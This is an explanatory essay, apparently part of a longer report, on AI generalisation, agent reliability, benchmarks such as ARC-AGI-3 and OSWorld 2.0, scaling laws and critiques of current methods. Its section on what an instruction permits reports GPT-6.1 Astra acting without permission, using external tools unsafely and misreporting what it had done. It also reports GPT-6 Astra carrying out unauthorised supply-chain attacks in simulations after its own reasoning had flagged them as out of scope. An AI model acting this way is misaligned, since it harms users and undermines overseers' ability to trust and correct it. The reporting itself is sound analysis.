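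By this standard, current training methods look very wasteful. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model had over 100,000 times as many. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II players in 2019 after imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. That is at least 2,500 times the 23 years of practice a person would get by playing 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35.

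Defenders of current methods reply that evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a model begins with random weights, so pretraining has to substitute for both evolution and childhood. Karpathy has described pretraining as a crude kind of evolution for this reason. The reply is partly right, but the human genome's three billion or so base pairs would fit into 750 megabytes, which is far too little to hold the knowledge in trillions of words. Evolution seems to have provided a good way of learning and some useful biases, and people still learn most of what they know from modest experience.

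The comparison is also unfair to models because a model trained on trillions of words learns about more languages and professions than any person could. Its developer can then copy it millions of times, spreading the cost of training across all the copies. Inefficient learning matters more where data is scarce. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for example, and many negotiations take place in private.

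The more useful comparison is how much new experience a trained model and an adult each need to learn something neither has seen before. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry, and people take about 30 seconds on average. In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved roughly 20% of the private puzzles by trying a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models improved little on the puzzles as they grew, until OpenAI's o1 and o3 did much better in late 2024 by reasoning at length before answering.

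ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format, but each puzzle requires several rules at once and takes people about five minutes. The winner of that year's contest solved 24%. According to the 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the best systems proposed a solution, checked it against the examples and tried again until it worked.

Two small systems from the same contest suggest that massive pretraining isn't essential for puzzles like these. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million weights, scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which had no pretraining and learned only from the puzzle in front of it, scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither system can do anything else, but they show that some methods can learn a good deal from very little data.

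High scores from the largest models are harder to interpret. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a model could generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until little in the real test was new to it. The test's designers believe something like this happened, deliberately or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in the grid by the colours ARC-AGI assigns to them, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

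### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and close copies of existing games. They also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

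To set the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games, assigning ten to each. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. Half of the attempts took less than 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as on whether it wins. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a actions, its score for that level is

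S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An AI that finished the first three levels with twice the human number of actions would score 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%, for the game. The foundation then averages the scores across games. It counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

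At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, on the 55 "semi-private" games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Because the formula squares the efficiency and gives early levels little weight, a model can make some progress and still score near zero, but these models rarely got far.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing context. For Astra, it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long histories.

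| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best like-for-like measure of progress is the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. TNW had made the same comparison before its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

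The model was the same in both columns, so the gap between them comes from what it could remember. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction tripled Sol's scores. With those settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

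In the earlier low-scoring runs, then, the models could work out unfamiliar rules to some extent, but they kept losing track of what they had worked out. This may also explain why the table shows Astra scoring twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. With reasoning off, a model may do more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Which harness is fairer depends on what is being tested. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter harness seems the better measure of what Astra can learn in one session. The Standard harness tests whether a model can pick out and record the information it will need later, a skill an agent needs on any task too long for its context. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness.

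Astra also learned efficiently. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI began to win. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

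ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings. Outsiders also don't know how many similar games OpenAI used in training. Astra is no longer the newest model, since Zvi's *AI #197* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest at the frontier. ARC-AGI-3 scores have little room left to rise in the Provider Adapter harness, but they could still rise by 37 points in the Standard harness.

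### Does the learning carry over to unfamiliar situations?

Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well in situations unlike those in the training data. It is difficult to test in commercial models because their developers do not publish that data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch on simple operations on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models were almost perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on but failed on new operations and new combinations of familiar ones. They often wrote out plausible steps and still reached the wrong answer. These models were tiny, however, and a model trained on millions of kinds of problem may have learned something more general.

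The *ARC-AGI-3* paper compares a frontier model's results when only the harness changes. Researchers developed harnesses while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on the full public set. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness's builders had supplied a strategy that suited some games, and the model could not find another strategy where theirs did not fit.

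Astra's results show that this weakness was not permanent. The semi-private games deliberately differ from the public ones, and neither of ARC Prize's harnesses contains a strategy for particular games. When it had tools for writing code, Astra also wrote programs to help itself play. In a maze game, it first wrote one to find routes, then others for combat and for predicting how guards would move.

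But Kriuk distinguishes unfamiliar situations where the inputs are new from those where the task itself changes over time or an opponent searches for the system's weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests the first kind, since its rules stay fixed while the player learns. AlphaStar's human opponents could study how it played and adjust, while its own weights stayed the same. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that a system could keep up with such opponents.

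### Which gaps already have a method?

Remembering what happened earlier in a task looks like an engineering problem. Compaction, retrieval and retained reasoning already work, and changing two settings tripled one model's score. Learning the rules of a small, unfamiliar game world increasingly looks like an engineering problem too, because Astra now does it in fewer moves than most people who finish the same games.

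Adding new facts to a model's weights is less settled. Methods exist, and experiments have sharply reduced forgetting, but those experiments cover only short series of updates. A product would have to learn new material for years without damaging old skills or passing one customer's secrets or mistakes on to another.

The largest gap is in learning from long experience when nobody supplies a score. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current reasoning models do best where they already have enough background knowledge and can check exactly whether an answer is right. A new manager has neither a complete manual nor a mark for each decision, yet usually has better judgement after a year. No established method lets a model improve in that way. There is also no reliable way to make models recognise the limits of their knowledge, a problem that Kriuk says greater scale has not fixed. A system that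 cannot detect its own errors will have trouble selecting which experiences to learn from.

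## Can current systems be trusted with long, open-ended and physical work?

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a job, and any uncorrected error ruins the job. If it corrects none of its errors, it will finish about 37% of 100-step jobs, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If it catches and corrects nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and it will finish about 90% of them. Success on long jobs therefore depends at least as much on how well a system catches its mistakes as on how rarely it makes them.

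### The argument from compounding errors

If e is the chance of an error at each step and c is the share of errors that the system repairs, the chance of completing a job of n steps is

P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

This assumes that the errors are independent and that the error rate stays the same throughout. With a 1% error rate, the formula gives:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
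| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Repairing nine errors in ten lets the system work about ten times longer at the same success rate, but success still declines exponentially.

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun argued against language models using a calculation in which errors are never repaired. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun argued that if every token has a chance e of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of n tokens has only a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being acceptable. He concluded that developers could not fix this without a major redesign.

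Taken literally, LeCun's formula predicts far too many failures. If one token in 1,000 were fatal, a model would get a 10,000-token answer right about once in 20,000 attempts, yet reasoning models now solve hard problems with answers of that length. Most wrong tokens are not fatal. A model can write a false line in a proof, notice the contradiction and go back, and an agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. The formula still applies to errors a system doesn't notice or cannot undo, and only measurement can show how common those are.

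### An agent's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same mathematics to METR's time horizons, which express the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work in a task. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of an isotope:

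S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach 16 hours.

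Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. But measured 80% horizons have been shorter than Ord's curve predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
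|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At least 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, which come from METR's smaller original task set. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. For Mythos Preview, even Naam's higher reading of about four hours is below the half-life model's prediction. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. The agents did worse than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, which implies that they do better than it predicts on longer ones.

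### What the mismatch means

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The number λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the risk of failure changes over time. If k is 1, the risk is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model tested, and an even lower k, about 0.37, for people. This convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put the typical k for agents at about 0.6.

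That change greatly affects estimates for very reliable work. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the measured pairs. The 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, or roughly 50 seconds for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks.

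The lower k for people could mean that they are better at correcting their own errors. In METR's early data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord noted that the lower k could also arise because the human data combine people of different ability.

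Combining easy and hard tasks can produce the same illusion for an agent. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing an easy task in each hour and a 50% chance of failing a hard one. If it starts 50 of each, 30 of the 100 tasks fail in the first hour. Of the remaining 45 easy and 25 hard tasks, 17 (24%) fail in the second hour. The failure rate drops from 30% to 24% because many of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the agent hasn't become more reliable.

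Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that fitting METR's curve or the Weibull cannot distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk, however much data is used. Repeating the same tasks gives more information. If the risk is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. Similarly, the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the usual one, but in an analysis that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.

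Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk in any model. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, the results pointed to a rising risk, but in the newer dataset the results depended on how METR obtained the human times. These conclusions rest on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. A rising risk might also mean only that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for agents.

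An agent that repeats a task tends to succeed every time or fail every time. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. Retrying therefore helps less than the basic formula suggests. But users can work around consistent failures if they or the agent can tell in advance which tasks it will fail.

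### Does a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 80% of questions right when it is 80% confident. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) found that the model was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but much less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Training a model to predict text therefore doesn't necessarily make it poorly calibrated.

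Scoring rules can encourage confident errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

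OpenAI reported how two of its 2025 models did on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. Any test that gives no credit for admitting ignorance rewards guessing.

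For agents, calibration also involves stopping for the user's input when needed. An agent that can't determine which of two invoices is correct can pick one and continue, and its user may never learn that there was a choice.

### What does an instruction permit?

A user who asks an agent to free up disk space rarely lists the files it may delete. A human assistant would infer that they can delete duplicate downloads but not the only copy of the accounts. An agent that never asks before deleting files will eventually delete something important, but asking about every file would make it of little use.

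On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its Codex coding tools in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, but it would also carry on without asking permission and sometimes use external tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

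Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at following instructions and intended goals, and that it sometimes misreported to users what it had or had not done. False reports make overstepping harder to correct, because people rely on an agent's account to find its mistakes. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off.

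One plausible explanation is that training an agent to push through obstacles also teaches it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle. OpenAI had not identified the cause when it shelved the model. It planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

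Evidence about GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI did release, is mixed. OpenAI reports that it stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated cybersecurity runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software the target relies on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute had turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have affected its behaviour.

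In some of those runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning identified an action as out of scope, but the model took it anyway, for example on the grounds that it was harmless. Better understanding of the instructions would not have prevented this, because the reasoning had already identified what they permitted.

### A test of complete computer-based jobs

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks in which they have to keep track of constraints, decide when to ask questions and check their own work. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Those in its predecessor took about two minutes.

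In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It has to read the company's policy, find the right amounts in a pile of receipts, match them to emails and bank records, and recover an employee's details from an old report. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working. If the evidence conflicts, the agent is supposed to ask a simulated user, who knows only certain facts.

The benchmark checks the final result against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, gives the two overall scores as

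Partial = 100 × (Σ sᵢ) / N

Complete = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

| Agent | Complete | Partial | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | About $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | About $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | About $26 |

An agent that misses one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% partial credit but no credit for completing the task. Near misses like this explain only part of the gap between the two scores. Opus 4.8 earned full marks on 20.6% of tasks and averaged 54.8% overall, so it must have averaged about 43% on the rest. A user would often have had to do much of the work on those tasks. How useful partly finished work is depends on how easily someone can tell which parts are right.

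Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. Compounding errors probably contributed to the decline, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because both agents also failed more than three quarters of the short tasks.

The agents were generally competent at clicking, typing and coding. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking the user, or did not check the result. Each model that *OSWorld 2.0* analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors. This is consistent with a low c in the formula for compounding errors, although effort is only an indirect measure of how many errors an agent catches.

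Some agents also did damage that the main score did not capture. One uploaded a software project along with a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

These results are from June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The test also mainly covers operating software through the screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a broader test, Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 professional tasks and also lets agents work through a text terminal. An agent that can do most of a job in code avoids some of the difficulty of reading a screen, but it may miss a condition that appears only on the screen.

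### Physical work

Developers could train language models on text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of how to handle objects. A video of someone washing a plate shows how the hand moves but not how hard the fingers press, and a robot with a different hand cannot simply copy the movement. Researchers therefore collect much of their data by having people steer robots by remote control, which is slow. Fifty people spent a year collecting the 350 hours of robot data in DROID, a public dataset released in 2024. Simulation is cheaper and has worked well for teaching robots to walk, but simulators model cloth, liquids and friction less accurately.

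Robot foundation models reduce the need for such data by combining recordings from many kinds of robot with images and text from the web. A robot can then use general knowledge of what a sink or laundry basket is for. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the training data, where it put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. About 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots in around 100 other homes. The company acknowledged that the model still often made mistakes in choosing what to do and in carrying it out.

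A later version, π*0.6, also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that this training had roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. The robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

Robotic factory work has advanced mainly by keeping the task fixed. The humanoid robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours. In January 2026 it showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run without human help. The factory figures are better evidence of endurance than of adaptability, and one successful dishwasher run does not show how often the robot would fail in other kitchens.

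Errors are also harder to repair in physical work, because a robot cannot restore a broken glass the way a software agent can restore a deleted file from a backup. The same error rate per step can therefore do more lasting damage, and developers cannot let a robot break thousands of objects while it learns.

Some definitions of AGI, including that of Morris and colleagues, leave out physical work because they concern cognitive ability. A paralysed person can still be highly intelligent, and a robot may fail because of weak motors or poor touch sensors. Definitions based on all human work are stricter because they include jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

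Some of what makes physical work difficult remains even when strength and dexterity are left out. Judging whether a stack of plates will fall takes an understanding of the physical world, which LeCun considers one of the main things current systems lack. A system can fail at that judgment even if it has no body.

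## Can present methods reach human level by scaling?

Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, their training data, or the computation used to train or run them. Much of the progress in language models since 2018 has come from scaling, and developers can predict some of its effects quite precisely. Researchers disagree about whether it can also give models lasting memory, or the judgement to catch their own mistakes on long tasks.

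### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

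Here C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, wherever the model starts. For an invented model with a loss of 3, the formula gives:

| Compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12.0% |

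Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The formula also cannot hold indefinitely, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) therefore added a floor, which they estimated at 1.69 for their data, and applied the power law only to the loss above it.

The loss is an average over all tokens, and an ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard sum, and training raises the model's probability for those answers from 1% to 99%. The model has learned to do the sums, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0005, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

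Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step problem rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many reported jumps in ability came from such all-or-nothing scoring. This makes the jumps less mysterious, but a forecaster still has to know which steps a task involves and how well the model does on each.

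The scaling law also covers only pretraining. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it reported that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as it spent more compute on reinforcement learning and on reasoning before each answer. That kind of curve measures an ability, but only for tasks that someone can score. The gains of o1 and o3 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles came partly from this change in how developers used compute, not only from more compute.

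### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". TechSpot described this as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models, but AAAI's phrase was broader and did not single out language models. The 76% may also be based on fewer than 475 people, since respondents could choose their topics and just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning.

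The phrase "current AI approaches" also covers more now than it did when AAAI's panel worked on its report, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Reasoning models were new then. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, built harnesses that manage a model's memory, and set thousands of agents to work on one problem. One respondent might call all this scaling, while another might count it as the new approach she thought AGI would need, so both could claim to have been right if AGI arrived next year.

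The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers did not think scaling present methods would be enough to reach human level. It gives little information about when human-level AI might arrive, because a respondent could have expected a new approach within a few years.

### Does predicting text give a system a model of the world?

Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if someone acts in it. In symbols, a world model is a function

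s′ = f(s, a)

where s is the present state, a is a possible action and s′ is the state that follows. A system with such a function can plan by trying out actions in its head, so to speak, and choosing the one with the best predicted result. A language model learns what people tend to write next, which LeCun considers a poor substitute.

Part of LeCun's argument is about data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Most of what the child learns about objects falling, rolling and breaking never appears in writing, because everyone already knows it. LeCun would instead train systems on video and have them predict an abstract description of what comes next, leaving out details such as the movement of every leaf.

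Not all of his specific predictions have held up. In a 2022 interview, he gave the example that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. He thought no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Chatbots were soon answering questions about this example correctly.

Experiments show that small models can learn world models, but that these can be defective. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Learning to predict moves had therefore led the model to track a board it had never seen. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it gave nearly perfect directions. But the street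 map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and its accuracy fell to about 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the real streets.

So predicting sequences can produce a world model, but accurate predictions do not guarantee a good one. Commercial systems also learn from images, audio and the results of their own actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to predict how the guards in an unfamiliar game would move. Those programs are a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a very simple world. His argument is strongest for physical work, where text leaves out most of what matters and robots still make basic mistakes.

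### Can neural networks learn abstract rules?

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not reliably learn rules that apply to any input. In one early example, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, the network answered 1110. This happened because each output had its own set of weights, and the weights for the last output had been trained only to produce 0. A person would have guessed that the rule was to copy the input.

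AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) collects arguments of this kind from Marcus and others. Networks of the time had trouble with hierarchical structure, with transferring what they had learned to different tasks, and with combining familiar parts in new ways (compositionality). In a 2017 experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, a network learned the command "jump" and phrases such as "walk twice", but almost always failed on "jump twice".

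Six years later, Lake and Baroni largely solved the problem they had identified. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. It learned to combine new words about as systematically as people did. The weakness had come from both the network and how researchers had trained it.

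Some other arguments on AI Impacts' list have held up only in part. In 2018 Rodney Brooks and Michael Jordan pointed to tasks that researchers had failed to solve for decades, including open-ended question answering and handling objects with a robot arm. Chatbots now routinely answer open-ended questions, but handling objects is still difficult for robots.

Marcus's remedy is to combine networks with symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Current agents already write and run programs, so they can apply an exact rule to any input without storing the rule in their weights. If such combinations count as present methods, Marcus's critique is a reason to expect present methods to do better than networks alone rather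 than to stall. The critique still leaves their reliability in question, because a neural network has to recognise which rule a situation calls for.

### A claimed proof that nobody can learn AGI from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like cognition by machine learning is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so quickly with its size that no computer could supply them.

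They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with a human behaviour. She must find a program A, no longer than a given length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation of size n, A(s) is the program's behaviour in it, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours for s, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get larger, though not too quickly, and the engineer only needs to succeed some of the time. According to the theorem, even this modest task is intractable.

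The proof works by reduction, which means it shows that solving one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. In the hard problem, someone draws pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and knows that either a short, efficient program always predicts y from x or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Deciding which is true is intractable under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. But someone with an efficient method for AI-by-Learning could decide it by running the method on the pairs and testing whether the resulting program beats a coin toss. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no such method exists.

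Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the weak point is D. The reduction requires a method that works for any distribution a computer can efficiently sample, but human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. For example, people playing chess make legal moves. The proof shows that no method can efficiently learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but it leaves open whether a method can efficiently learn human behaviour.

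Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "AGI" in the proof with the recognition of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

A defender could reply that people can follow any algorithm, including ones designed to be impossible to learn from their outputs, such as encryption. If so, human behaviour would include some of the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that people can do little of this without pen and paper, and that the task may become learnable if the training data includes their written steps. Developers could also give a system the algorithm as code. He adds that learning methods have built-in biases, which can make structured problems far easier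 to solve than they would be by blind search.

This objection defeats the proof as stated, but it doesn't show that human-like cognition is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Even a repaired proof might not establish how much compute is needed for situations of the size people face, because it would describe how difficulty grows as situations become larger.

### Objections in principle

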